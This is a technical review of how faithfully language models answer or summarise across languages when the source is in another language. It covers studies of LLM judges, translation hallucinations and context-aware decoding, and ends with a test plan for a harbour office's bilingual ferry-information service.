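In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow seem to have found the opposite of what MEA found. They had three models summarise text from screenshots in English and nine other languages or varieties. They report that each model's faithfulness scores varied by at most 0.12 points on a ten-point scale.

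However, the models never had to summarise across languages. Professional translators first put the screenshot text into each language, and the judge compared each summary with the source text in the same language. In the two-by-two design, this covers English summaries of English text and German summaries of German text, but not German summaries of English text. The result is not evidence against fidelity drift, because the test included no language mismatch that could cause it.

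It does suggest that, for these texts, models are hardly less faithful, if at all, when they work entirely in another language. But the languages were all well resourced, such as German, Japanese and Portuguese, and the texts were short (one example has 108 words). Results for longer texts may vary more between languages. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that factuality scores for summaries of EU legal texts in 24 languages were generally higher for languages with more resources, though with exceptions.

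The scores may also be too coarse to show a difference. All the average hallucination scores were between 9.95 and 10, where 10 means no hallucination. Fahimi and colleagues treat this as a failure of measurement and don't draw conclusions about the effect of language. In another test, they had models condense several documents into 100 words, and the scores fell to between 3.6 and 7.0. The researchers read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and found that the judge had often counted left-out details as unsupported claims.

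Their alternative is to list the source's facts in advance, label each as a main point or a supporting detail, and calculate:

score = share of main points kept × (1 − share of supporting details kept)

This separates omissions from inventions, but it rewards a summary for dropping details, some of which can be important qualifications. According to one screenshot, switching off camera access blocks most apps, but some desktop apps may still be able to use the camera. The exception for desktop apps counted as a supporting detail. A summary by GPT-4o kept three of the four main points and two of the three details, including the exception, and scored 0.25. A smaller model's summary kept only two main points and one detail, left out the exception, and scored higher, at 0.33.

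If the ferry's possible move to the east pier also counted as a supporting detail, a summary that mentioned it correctly would score lower than one that left it out.

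## Checking an answer against sources in another language

A service can check a reply against its sources before the user reads it, and researchers need the same kind of check to count unfaithful answers. The checker is usually an LLM judge, which can misread either text when comparing a Bengali reply with an English notice, just as the model that wrote the reply could.

### The steps of a check

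Suppose the reply is "The ferry leaves at 07:40. On Fridays it leaves from the east pier, and you can buy tickets on board." The checker first splits this into claims about the time, the pier and the tickets, because one verdict on the whole reply would not show which parts are wrong. Alfano and colleagues found that their judges did better when they assessed a summary one sentence at a time. Even a single sentence can need splitting, since the second one in this reply contains two claims.

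Next, the checker looks for a passage that supports each claim. This is easy in a three-sentence notice, but a large collection requires another search. If that search misses the English notice, a faithful Bengali claim will look unsupported.

The checker then decides whether the passage supports the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Researchers call this task natural language inference. The claim about the time passes. The claim about the pier fails because "may leave" doesn't imply "leaves", and the claim about the tickets fails because the notice doesn't mention them. The check can't show whether the ticket claim came from memory, so it detects unfaithful content without identifying it as prior intrusion.

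A judge needs to see the source itself. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on one set of questions was 85.2% with the source and 64.5% without it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful answers a judge accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. In another of the paper's tests, a judge given a reference text instead of the source article did no better than one given neither, because it flagged faithful sentences that the reference didn't cover.

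To catch omissions, such as a missing boarding rule, the checker has to list the important facts in the source and look for each one in the reply. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* used this check and also checked whether each sentence in a summary was faithful to the source. Its human annotators agreed more about whether a summary contained a listed fact (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether a sentence was faithful (0.58), but someone still has to decide which facts to list.

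### Three ways to cross the language gap

A checker can compare the reply with the source directly, translate the reply into the source's language, or translate the source into the reply's language. Suppose an English source says that a ferry "may leave" from the east pier on Fridays, meaning that it might, and a German reply uses "darf" (it is allowed) instead of "kann" (it is possible). Readers of the reply will think the ferry has permission to use the pier on Fridays. Any of the three methods can miss this error.

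| Method | What the judge compares | How the error can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | English notice and German reply | The judge treats "darf" as equivalent to "may" |
| Translate the reply back | English notice and English version of the reply | "Darf" becomes "may", which matches the notice exactly |
| Translate the source | German version of the notice and German reply | The translator also chooses "darf", so the two match |

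Back-translation can also restore a qualification that the reply dropped completely. If the translating model is given the notice, it may write "may leave" where the German has only "leaves", so it should translate the reply without the notice in its input. Conversely, if the reply correctly uses "kann" but the translator writes "leaves", the judge will flag a faithful claim.

If the source is translated, a bilingual employee can correct the translation once, and every later check can use it. But if the same model translates the source and writes the answers, it may make the same mistake in both, and the check will miss it. Judging answers directly against the original source avoids translation errors, but it needs a judge that is good at both languages, and a reviewer who reads only one of them can't easily verify its decisions.

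There is little evidence on which method works best. Alfano and colleagues compared judging answers in their original language with translating everything into English first. Translation improved balanced accuracy in Hindi by 0.7 to 4.1 points for all four models they tested. In German, Spanish and French, it lowered accuracy in nine of twelve cases. However, each answer was in the same language as its source, so the experiment doesn't show how to compare a Hindi answer with an English document.

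*Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested pairs of sentences in different languages. Six models sometimes did better on these mixed pairs than on pairs in one language, but scores on mixed pairs could still be low. Gemma 7B, for example, scored 32.9% with English and Hindi, about what random guessing would score on the usual three-way version of this task.

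### Tracing answers to passages

*Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of whether retrieved passages support answers when the two may be in different languages. The study used CORA, a 2021 system that searches Wikipedia in many languages and gives short answers in the language of the question. People judged whether a passage supported an answer for about 10,000 examples in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. One group worked in the language of the question and another in English, using Google Translate for any text that was in a different language.

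The two groups disagreed on 4.1% to 10.5% of examples, depending on the language. Disagreement was higher for translated passages only in Russian, and the researchers found no case in the data where a translation error had caused it. Some of the disagreement seems to have come from what raters already knew. English-speaking raters accepted a passage describing the US as "composed of 50 states" as support for the answer that the country has 50 states, but Telugu speakers didn't accept the Telugu version. Translation therefore seems workable for checking short answers such as names and numbers, though these rarely depend on a word like "may".

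Even among answers that exactly matched the expected one, many had no supporting passage: 6.9% in Telugu, 19.6% in Finnish, about 33% in Bengali and Russian, and 46.9% in Japanese. For example, CORA correctly answered "Burmese" when asked for the mother tongue of the Marma people, but its source passage, which was about Burmese, did not mention them. The answer may have come from the model's training, or the model may have guessed it from the subject of the passage.

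These answers are correct but unfaithful. They are not evidence of fidelity drift, because the supporting passages that existed were mostly in the language of the question. In each language, at most 4.0% of answers were supported only by an English passage.

Muller and colleagues also trained models to do the checking. Google's PaLM 2, trained on 250 of the human judgments, matched the raters on 92% to 96% of examples. An English-only model, given everything translated into English, matched them on 91% to 95%. Simply searching the passage for the answer's exact wording scored 86% to 90%, even though this method rejects transliterated names, because most answers had no support.

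### Judges that work outside English

Most newer evaluators test whether a checker that works in English also works when the source and the answer are both in another language, such as Hindi. This doesn't show whether the checker can compare a Bengali reply with an English notice.

Alfano and colleagues trained small models to judge faithfulness without human labels. A model summarised a document, then wrote a version of the document with contradictory facts and summarised that too. Sentences from the second summary should be unfaithful to the original document. The model judged each sentence, and the researchers trained it on the judgments that came out as expected. Averaged over tests in seven languages, Qwen2.5 7B's balanced accuracy rose from 65.1% to 77.4%, close to the 80.0% of a model ten times its size. Training only on English documents worked best overall and raised the model's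 Hindi score from 57.5% to 81.3%.

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) also relied on English training. Its judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on a list of specific questions, and a small network trained on human verdicts in English turned the scores into a decision. The table compares this method with asking the same model, Qwen3-235B, directly whether a news summary is faithful. Each summary was in the same language as its article.

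| Language | Asked directly | With a list of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| French | 74.3% | 82.4% |
| Swahili | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Thai | 72.6% | 75.1% |
| Arabic | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Hindi | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Burmese | 70.2% | 67.7% |
| Amharic | 54.7% | 64.7% |

The list of questions helped in every language except Burmese, but in Amharic the better score is still only about 15 points above guessing.

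*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* found a smaller difference between English and Chinese. Models summarised English documents and Chinese translations of them, so here too each summary was in the same language as its source. GPT-4o's faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.61 with human scores in English and 0.52 in Chinese. For Qwen2.5 72B, the best of the four judges, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.59. Less reliable human labels probably don't explain the difference, because the annotators agreed with each other slightly more in Chinese.

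Thoresen and Smart built detectors that mark individual unsupported words, again with the source and the answer in the same language. To create training data, they had GPT-5-mini insert errors into correct answers and record which words it changed. They trained detectors for 30 European languages but reported hallucination rates for only four. The detectors labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and German on a test with the same kind of artificial errors.

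Real errors may be harder to find. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, trained a similar detector and tested it against labels from the model that inserted the errors and against labels from people. On a 0-to-100 scale, its score was 11.0 to 24.5 points lower with human labels, depending on the language.

A detector that checks each token is also more likely to wrongly flag an answer with more tokens, and models often split words in low-resource languages into more tokens. If the detector wrongly flags 0.2% of tokens, independently of one another, it will flag at least one token in 3.9% of faithful answers with 20 tokens and 7.7% of those with 40. This could explain a little of the large gap that Thoresen and Smart found between English and Icelandic.

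Another kind of detector examines a model's internal numbers as it processes an answer. In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) tested such a detector on questions and answers translated together from English into French, Bengali and Amharic. They measured how often it gave a false answer a higher suspicion score than a true one, where guessing would give 50%. With Mistral 7B on one data set, the rate was 98.4% in English, 96.2% in French, 89.1% in Bengali and 78.5% in Amharic.

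As described, the method takes only a question and an answer, so it tests factual correctness rather than faithfulness to a document. If the model learned in training that the ferry leaves at 08:00, the detector might even rate the faithful answer of 07:40 as more likely to be wrong. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their commercial models.

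Judges that are given a text can also rely on memorized facts instead. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges a false reference answer and asked whether other answers agreed with it. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% with false ones, often because it rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The study didn't compare languages, but it suggests that a weaker judge could reject an answer that faithfully gives the source's time of 07:40 because it has memorized 08:00.

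### How a judge can create a false gap

As an invented example, suppose a model makes unfaithful claims 5% of the time in both English and Bengali, but the judge is worse at Bengali.

| | English answers | Bengali answers |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors the judge catches | 90% | 70% |
| Good claims the judge wrongly flags | 2% | 8% |
| Error rate the judge reports | 6.4% | 11.1% |

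Among 1,000 English claims, the judge catches 45 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 good claims, so it flags 64 in total. In Bengali it catches 35 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags 76 good claims, so it flags 111. The model therefore appears almost twice as unfaithful in Bengali, though its answers contain the same number of errors in both languages. The judge is not unusually bad, since its balanced accuracy in Bengali is 81%, about the same as the average for Sheth and colleagues' judge on answers to questions in German, French, Spanish and Hindi.

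Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Written for error rates, it is:

true error rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For English this gives (6.4 − 2) / (90 − 2), and for Bengali (11.1 − 8) / (70 − 8). Both equal 5%.

The correction needs people to label a sample of claims to estimate how often the judge is wrong. With 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful claims labelled in each language, the margin of error under Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula is about ±3 points for English and ±8 for Bengali, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. An estimate of 5% plus or minus 8 points is of little use. Labelling 1,000 faithful Bengali claims would reduce the margin to about ±2.7 points. Faithful claims matter most because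 they are far more common, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate has a large effect.

The sample also has to be in the same language as the result being corrected. Using the English judge's rates to correct the Bengali result would give 10.3%, compared with 5% for English, so the correction would slightly widen the false gap. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when researchers use one set of judge error rates for two different models. In one case, the corrected results ranked the worse model first with high confidence.

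Researchers often don't check LLM judges against trusted labels in the languages where checking matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges on several languages or on low-resource ones. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but some of the 23 did so only in English. Three other papers used judges on low-resource languages without any such comparison.

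Obaid ul Islam and colleagues corrected for their detector's performance in each of 30 languages. After accounting for the length of answers, they found no apparent relationship between hallucination rates and how much text a language has online. But they checked answers to general questions against Wikipedia, so they measured something closer to factual correctness than to faithfulness.

Their correction used precision, the share of flagged text that is actually wrong. Precision depends on how common errors are. In the English column above, it is 70% when 5% of the claims are wrong, but would be 98% if half were. Precision measured on a test set with many inserted errors can therefore leave the corrected rate too high.

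A judge's errors can also hide a real gap between languages. If 10% of Bengali claims were wrong, and a lenient judge caught half of them but also flagged 1.5% of the correct ones, it would report an error rate of about 6.4%, the same as in English.

Researchers would need separate detection and false-alarm rates for each combination of source and answer language to measure fidelity drift, because evaluator errors that depend on the language pair don't cancel out in the two-by-two design. Tests of evaluators on sources and answers in the same language can't provide these rates.

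### What a citation is worth to someone who can't read it

A passenger who reads Bengali but not English may follow a citation to the English notice, recognise the digits in "07:40" and notice that the reply gave 08:00. The passenger can't tell that the reply left out a "may", or that it gave the time boarding closes, ten minutes before departure, as the time boarding begins. The citation is still useful because a bilingual friend or an employee can later check the reply against the notice, and the web address may show whether the page belongs to the harbour office.

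The service could also show the English sentence that supports each claim next to a Bengali translation, so the passenger wouldn't have to translate a whole page to find it. Ideally a different system would translate the sentence, since the model that wrote the reply might repeat its own mistake.

But the cited passage has to support the answer. Muller and colleagues found that the passage CORA's search ranked highest supported 25.8% of answers on average. Using an automatic checker to choose among the retrieved passages raised this to 36.8%. No choice could have raised it above 41.3%, because none of the retrieved passages supported the other answers. If a service attaches a link to those answers anyway, a reader who doesn't know the source's language can't tell that the source doesn't support them.

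## Building and testing services that answer in many languages

Suppose the harbour office has all its notices in English and wants to answer questions in Bengali. As with summaries, it can translate the notices first, translate an answer that the model writes in English, or have the model write in Bengali directly from the English notices. These designs change the language at different points, so each prevents some errors and allows others.

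| Design | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the documents first | Misreading foreign-language evidence, or favouring a document for its language | One mistranslated notice misleads everyone who asks about it |
| Answer in English, then translate | Weak reasoning in Bengali, replies in the wrong language | The translator picks the wrong sense of a word or changes a fact |
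| Answer directly | Errors from a separate translator | The model has to read, reason and write across languages in one step |

Translating the whole collection in advance also helps the search, because a Bengali question can then match a Bengali notice. None of the three designs stops the model from answering 08:00 from memory, so that problem needs a separate remedy.

### Translating the question or the documents

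Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2026), in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task*, compared four designs on factual questions that Wikipedia can answer:

- search only pages in the question's language
- translate the question into English and search only English pages
- search pages in many languages and give the model the results untranslated
- search pages in many languages and translate the results into English

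The model always had to reply in the question's language. The table shows how many points of accuracy each step added, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model | Searching in the question's language, compared with no search | Searching in many languages as well | Translating the results into English as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +8.9 | +5.4 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | +7.9 | +7.1 | +2.9 |
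| Command-R | +8.2 | +5.7 | +2.2 |

Finding more evidence helped more than translating it. Translating the question instead of the documents did much worse. On the question set MKQA, GPT-4o scored 46.5% with translated questions and 60.4% with translated documents, partly because the search with translated questions covered only English pages. One Spanish question, whose answer was Mozart, asked who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar", a children's song with the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". Google Translate turned the title into "Tinkerbell of the Place", and the search returned pages about Peter Pan.

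Most of the passages were already in the question's language, including 86% of those retrieved for the German questions in MKQA. Translating them into English created a language mismatch, but accuracy rose. GPT-4o gained 1.2 points in German, 7.1 in Thai and 8.3 in Korean. For these questions, having evidence the model can read easily seems to matter more than having it in the question's language. English also worked better than other common languages. On Finnish questions, GPT-4o scored 60.4% with untranslated passages, 65.3% with English translations and 55.2% with Russian ones.

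Models given English passages also replied in the right language more often, which could have produced the gain by itself. To check this, Ranaldi and colleagues translated all the answers into English before scoring them. On MKQA, Llama's advantage from translated passages stayed at 3.9 points on a measure of shared characters, and Command-R's fell only from 2.3 to 1.9. (GPT-4o's scores for translated passages are the same in both versions of this comparison, which is probably a copying error.)

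The study measured accuracy, so it can't show whether the answers became more faithful, though one example suggests that they sometimes did. Asked in Korean who made the song "Barbie Girl", Llama credited Mozart "in collaboration with contemporary pop producers", even though one of the English and Korean passages it received named the band Aqua. When all the passages were in English, it answered Aqua. Accuracy rose by another 1.3 to 3.5 points when GPT-4o, rather than Google Translate, translated the passages. Some of that gain could come from GPT-4o filling in or correcting facts from memory, which would make the translations less faithful to the original pages.

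*CroSearch-R1* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) translates in the other direction, into the language of the question. The system first searches in that language. If the model decides it needs more evidence, the system searches in the other languages and translates what it finds. Before answering, the model compares the new evidence with the original results in short statements of fact.

The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The models attempted each question several times, starting their search and reasoning in a different language each time. On MKQA questions in English, French, Thai and Arabic, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.9% and the 7-billion-parameter model 45.9%, compared with 29.6% and 33.2% for ordinary retrieval with no extra training.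 Search-R1, an earlier method that also trains a model to search repeatedly, is the fairer comparison. It scored 36.8% and 42.8% when adapted to several languages, so about 3 to 4 points of the improvement come from the new way of handling languages. The smaller model's advantage over Search-R1 was 9.3 points in French and only 0.6 in Arabic.

Removing the translation and comparison of evidence lowered the smaller model's score by 2.4 points, and removing the multilingual attempts lowered it by 2.5. The paper describes these as the most important parts, but replacing the training reward with one for exact matches lowered the score by 12 points. The original reward counts how many three-character sequences from the expected answer appear in the model's answer. It doesn't penalise extra text, so it could encourage unsupported additions that the accuracy score wouldn't reveal.

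The comparison step is also risky for a grounded service because it requires the model to resolve contradictions before it answers, so the passenger may not learn that two notices disagree.

Neither study compares translation into English with translation into the reader's language on the same system. The passenger can read the Bengali version and check the answer, which is an advantage that an accuracy score can't measure.

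### Translating the answer

A service that answers in English and then translates the answer can lose information that only the question contains. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Malay question about what people eat first when breaking their fast in Ramadan. The model correctly answered "Dates" in English. The translating step received only that word and produced "Tarikh", which means a calendar date. When it was also given the original question, it produced "Kurma", the fruit.

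The researchers compared the two versions of the translating step on ten sets of questions, covering 285 languages, with three models. In the fuller version, this step received the original question, its English translation and the model's reasoning as well as the English answer. The fuller version did significantly better in 18 of 30 combinations of model and question set, and there was no significant difference in ten. An LLM judge compared 300 pairs of open-ended answers and preferred the fuller version in 36.3% and the plain one in 16.3%, with the rest tied. Most of the benefit came from including the original question.

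However, the fuller version also lets the last step change the answer. Asked in Portuguese for the main ingredient of chanfana, a model reasoned in English that the dish was Spanish and answered lamb. The last step, given the Portuguese question, identified the dish as Portuguese and changed the answer to goat. Most of these tests supplied no documents, so correcting a mistake from memory was an improvement. In a grounded service, the same step could wrongly replace "07:40" in the English answer with "08:00" from memory. The translating step should still be given the passenger's question, so that it can choose the right sense of each word, but its instructions should forbid it to change any fact. The service can then check the Bengali answer against the notice.

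Translating the question into English first is another source of error. An LLM judge rated 65% of GPT-4o-mini's translations faithful, compared with 40% of Llama 3.1 8B's and 27% of Mistral 7B's. About 21% of GPT-4o-mini's translations had formatting faults, such as a missing or repeated answer option, and 7.5% changed an action, a condition or a quantity.

In the study by Ryu and colleagues, writing summaries in English first clearly helped only the smallest model. Mazumder and colleagues found that working through English usually beat answering directly, but their models were also fairly weak by 2026 standards. Developers using a strong model should test direct answers before adding a translation step.

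### How often translation invents something

The hallucination rates of 33% to 60% reported for language models' translations in 2025 come from a test that consists entirely of texts on which models had already failed. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, for instance, described the results under the heading "High Hallucination Rates Across the Board". Rates this high in ordinary use would make translation useless as a remedy, but the test doesn't measure how often models hallucinate on ordinary texts.

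Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, had four commercial models translate 370,000 English texts for each of 11 languages, producing about 16 million translations. Three LLM judges checked the translations for hallucinations, and professional linguists reviewed those that at least two judges had flagged. The researchers then tested 17 models on the source texts from the 5,435 confirmed cases. GPT-4o-mini did best, hallucinating in 33.2% of cases. Most of the others stayed below about 58%, and one small translation model reached 84%.

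The 33% is therefore the rate on texts chosen because they had caused at least one failure. About one in 3,000 of the original translations was a confirmed case. In the unselected text, the rate was highest for passages under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, and lowest for passages of 100 to 499 characters. The higher rate for short passages is a reason not to send "07:40" or "Dates" to a translator without context.

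However, the 0.24% figure covers only text left untranslated, the wrong language, pointless repetition and invented additions. A translation that drops the "may" from the sentence about the east pier wouldn't count. All 11 target languages have plenty of training text, so the rates could be much higher for languages with less, such as Bengali or Fon.

Additions are the most worrying hallucinations for a service because they can look natural. In one English sentence, the speaker mentioned getting a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Additions made up 68.8% of the hallucinations from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, while most of GPT-4o-mini's were output in the wrong language. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) also reports that language models add fluent text that is hard to detect because it is only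 partly detached from the source.

If the harbour office has 50 notices, it should translate them in advance and have a bilingual employee check every time, name and condition. A company with hundreds of thousands of changing articles can't do that. It can translate passages as the search finds them or answer directly from the originals, whichever does better in its own tests. XRAG also found the largest gains from translating the evidence, but the models it tested date from 2024.

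### Reducing the influence of memory

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which changes how a model chooses each token. The model processes the question twice, with and without the document. Each possible next token gets a score, or logit, from both runs, and the method combines them:

new score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it

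If the model gives a token a high score even without the document, the token probably comes from memory, so subtracting the second score makes it less likely. Tokens that score higher with the document become more likely. The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

In this invented case, the notice gives 07:40, the model remembers 08:00, and a is 0.5.

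| Token | With the notice | Without the notice | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:40 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| 08:00 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.05 |

The remembered time, 08:00, would have scored higher than the notice's time, 07:40, by 2.2 to 2.0, but now the notice's time scores higher, by 2.75 to 2.05. If the model always picks the highest score, it answers 07:40. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, 07:40 is only about twice as likely as 08:00, so 08:00 would still appear in about a third of the answers that give one of the two times.

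Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on passages with swapped names, like those Longpre and colleagues used. LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. FLAN-T5 11B, which had more training in following instructions, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. On unaltered passages, its rate fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports the same trade-off in six newer models with up to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding raised their average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the models had memorized, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. On the ordinary passages, it made the models get 7.1% of the answers wrong that they had previously gotten right. Doubling the strength of the decoding adjustment increased the loss on these passages to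 7.7 points. Since real passages rarely contradict what a model has memorized, a service could easily lose more right answers than it gains.

Lee, Park and Lim's alternative makes two comparisons. One replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it, and the other replaces the passage with an unrelated one:

new score = normal score + 1.0 × (normal score − score with the opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (normal score − score with an unrelated passage)

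The opposite instruction changes the scores mainly when the passage contradicts the model's memory, so the service can weight that comparison heavily with little effect on ordinary questions. The method gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but it made 3.7% of the correct answers wrong.

Neither method seems to have been tested in published work with a question in one language and a document in another. The closest work is *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (2023), which applies a similar subtraction to translation. The subtraction penalises translations that would be just as likely for a random other source text, or also likely if the user had asked for a different language.

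The subtraction may work poorly in the Bengali case. The run without the document contains only the Bengali question, so it shows what the model recalls in Bengali. If the ferry's English name in the notice triggers an English memory of 08:00, that memory will be missing from the run without the document, and the subtraction won't remove it.

The method could also increase language drift, because an English notice makes English words more likely. Suppose the Bengali word for "east" scores 2.0 with the notice and 1.8 without it, while the English word scores 1.0 with the notice and −2.0 without it. With a = 0.5, the new scores are 2.1 for Bengali and 2.5 for English, so the model switches to English. Soft constrained decoding might offset this drift, but the combination would need to be tested.

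Context-aware decoding doesn't help when the model can't read a notice, because its scores with and without the notice will be almost the same. If the search returns the wrong ferry's timetable, the method will make the model follow that timetable more closely. It also takes about twice the computing time of ordinary decoding, according to *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024). A service needs the model's scores for every token to use it, which usually means running an open model.

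### What audits of public chatbots show

For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested six AI models with web search switched on. Researchers asked each model 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and compared the 1,800 answers with official information. They rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones. GPT-5.5 scored 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and 38%.

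Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from answers that were incomplete or unclear. Typically, a Spanish answer got the main point right but left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. Outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so length doesn't explain the missing details. Literal translation sometimes added errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

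Some of the errors resemble the ferry example. Arizona voters used to have five business days after an election to fix a mismatched signature, but in 2026 they have five calendar days. Five of the six models gave the old deadline. They could have learned it in training or found it on an outdated page, and the answer alone doesn't show which. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find.

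The audit doesn't isolate the effect of answering in a different language from the source. The chatbots chose their own sources, and analysts sorted the citations by type of website, not by language. A Spanish answer might draw on a Spanish page, an English page or no source. The audit also didn't test a model answering in Spanish from a Spanish version of the same official page. The analysts checked answers against the election rules, not the pages each chatbot had retrieved, so the scores measure correctness and completeness rather than faithfulness. Each question was asked once per model and language, and researchers reached five of the six models through APIs, which may behave differently from the public apps. The news test by Suzgun and colleagues can't isolate the effect of a language mismatch either, because its chatbots also chose their own sources.

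Only a third of the answers to the practical questions that cited no sources were complete, and in Spanish less than a tenth were. The researchers think the models had probably not searched at all for these answers. A grounded service should record whether a search took place and block any answer that has no source passage.

The other result is that answers left out an exception to a rule more often when the question was broad. Utah asks for four identification digits on a mail ballot, but officials can verify the signature instead if the digits are missing. When researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained that a signature could be used instead. A test that asks only direct questions would miss most of these omissions.

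### A test plan for an operator

The harbour office can run a useful test in a few weeks if it has bilingual reviewers. It should start with the language pairs its passengers use most and add at least one language the model is likely to handle badly. For English notices, German and Bengali would be reasonable choices, because German shares the English alphabet and much of the vocabulary, while Bengali does not. If users can set the answer language separately from the question language, the test has to include combinations of the two.

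The office chooses about 300 facts from its own notices. As in CLEAR, it records how the model answers questions about each fact in each language without the notices, then alters the notices to contradict those answers. Human translators produce the Bengali versions. The test also includes the unaltered notices, because a remedy such as context-aware decoding can improve answers from altered documents while making answers from unaltered ones worse. The office must keep the altered notices out of the live service.

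**Run every kind of case.** Each row below tests a different failure, using the same ferry for simplicity.

| What the model receives with a Bengali question | Faithful reply | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| English notice altered to 07:40 | 07:40 | 08:00 suggests that memory has replaced the notice |
| The same notice in Bengali | 07:40 | Failures here too mean that the mismatch isn't the only cause |
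| English notice about an invented ferry | The time in the notice | The model reads or translates poorly |
| English notice with "may leave from the east pier", and a broad question about Friday | Keeps the "may" | The answer loses qualifications |
| Only a bus timetable | The documents don't give the ferry's time | The model falls back on memory or borrows a bus time |
| English notice with 07:40 and Bengali notice with 07:50 | Both times and their sources | The model hides the conflict |

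The second row is the same-language control, which matters especially for small models. Thoresen and Smart found unsupported content in up to 60% of the answers that Qwen3-0.6B gave in Icelandic from Icelandic articles.

The office should also ask the questions in English with both versions of the notice, to complete the two-by-two design. Suppose Bengali answers give the remembered time in 9% of cases with English notices and 3% with Bengali notices, while English answers give it in 2% of cases with English notices and 4% with Bengali notices. A mismatch between the languages of the notice and the answer then raises the rate by an average of (9 + 4 − 2 − 3) / 2 = 4 percentage points, and translating the notices before answering looks promising. If the rate for Bengali answers were 8% even with Bengali notices, translating the notices would hardly help, and the office should try answering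 in English and translating the answer.

A test should run each case twice, once with the right passage supplied and once through the full search. If the system answers correctly only when given the passage, the search needs repair, and a different translator or a stricter instruction won't help. The final round of testing should use the actual product with all its settings and repeat each question, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

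**People should check each language.** Software can find every answer that contains the remembered time or lacks the notice's time. Reviewers fluent in both languages should read all of these and a random sample of the answers that passed. If they find no errors in 300 passed answers, the true error rate among such answers is probably below 1%. With only 30, it could be as high as about 10%. The office can also use the reviewers' labels to correct for an LLM judge's errors, separately for each pair of languages. Omissions and lost qualifications made up most of the gap between English and Spanish in the election audit, so reviewers should record them as well as false claims.

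**The service needs rules for when not to answer.** If no retrieved passage supports an answer, the service should tell the passenger in Bengali that the notices don't contain it, and offer a telephone number. An instruction in the prompt can't guarantee this. When Lee, Park and Lim gave their six models English passages that lacked the answer and told them to reply "unknown", the models did so only 44.1% of the time. Their decoding method raised this to 50.0%. The service therefore needs a separate check that can block the answer. The office should also count, for each language, how often the service declines a question that the notices do answer, because a checker that is weak in Bengali might reject good Bengali answers.

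Every answer should quote the English sentence it is based on, with a Bengali translation beside it. Times, prices, names and booking codes should appear at least once exactly as they do in the notice. If the office has checked a Bengali version of the notice, the answer can also link to it.

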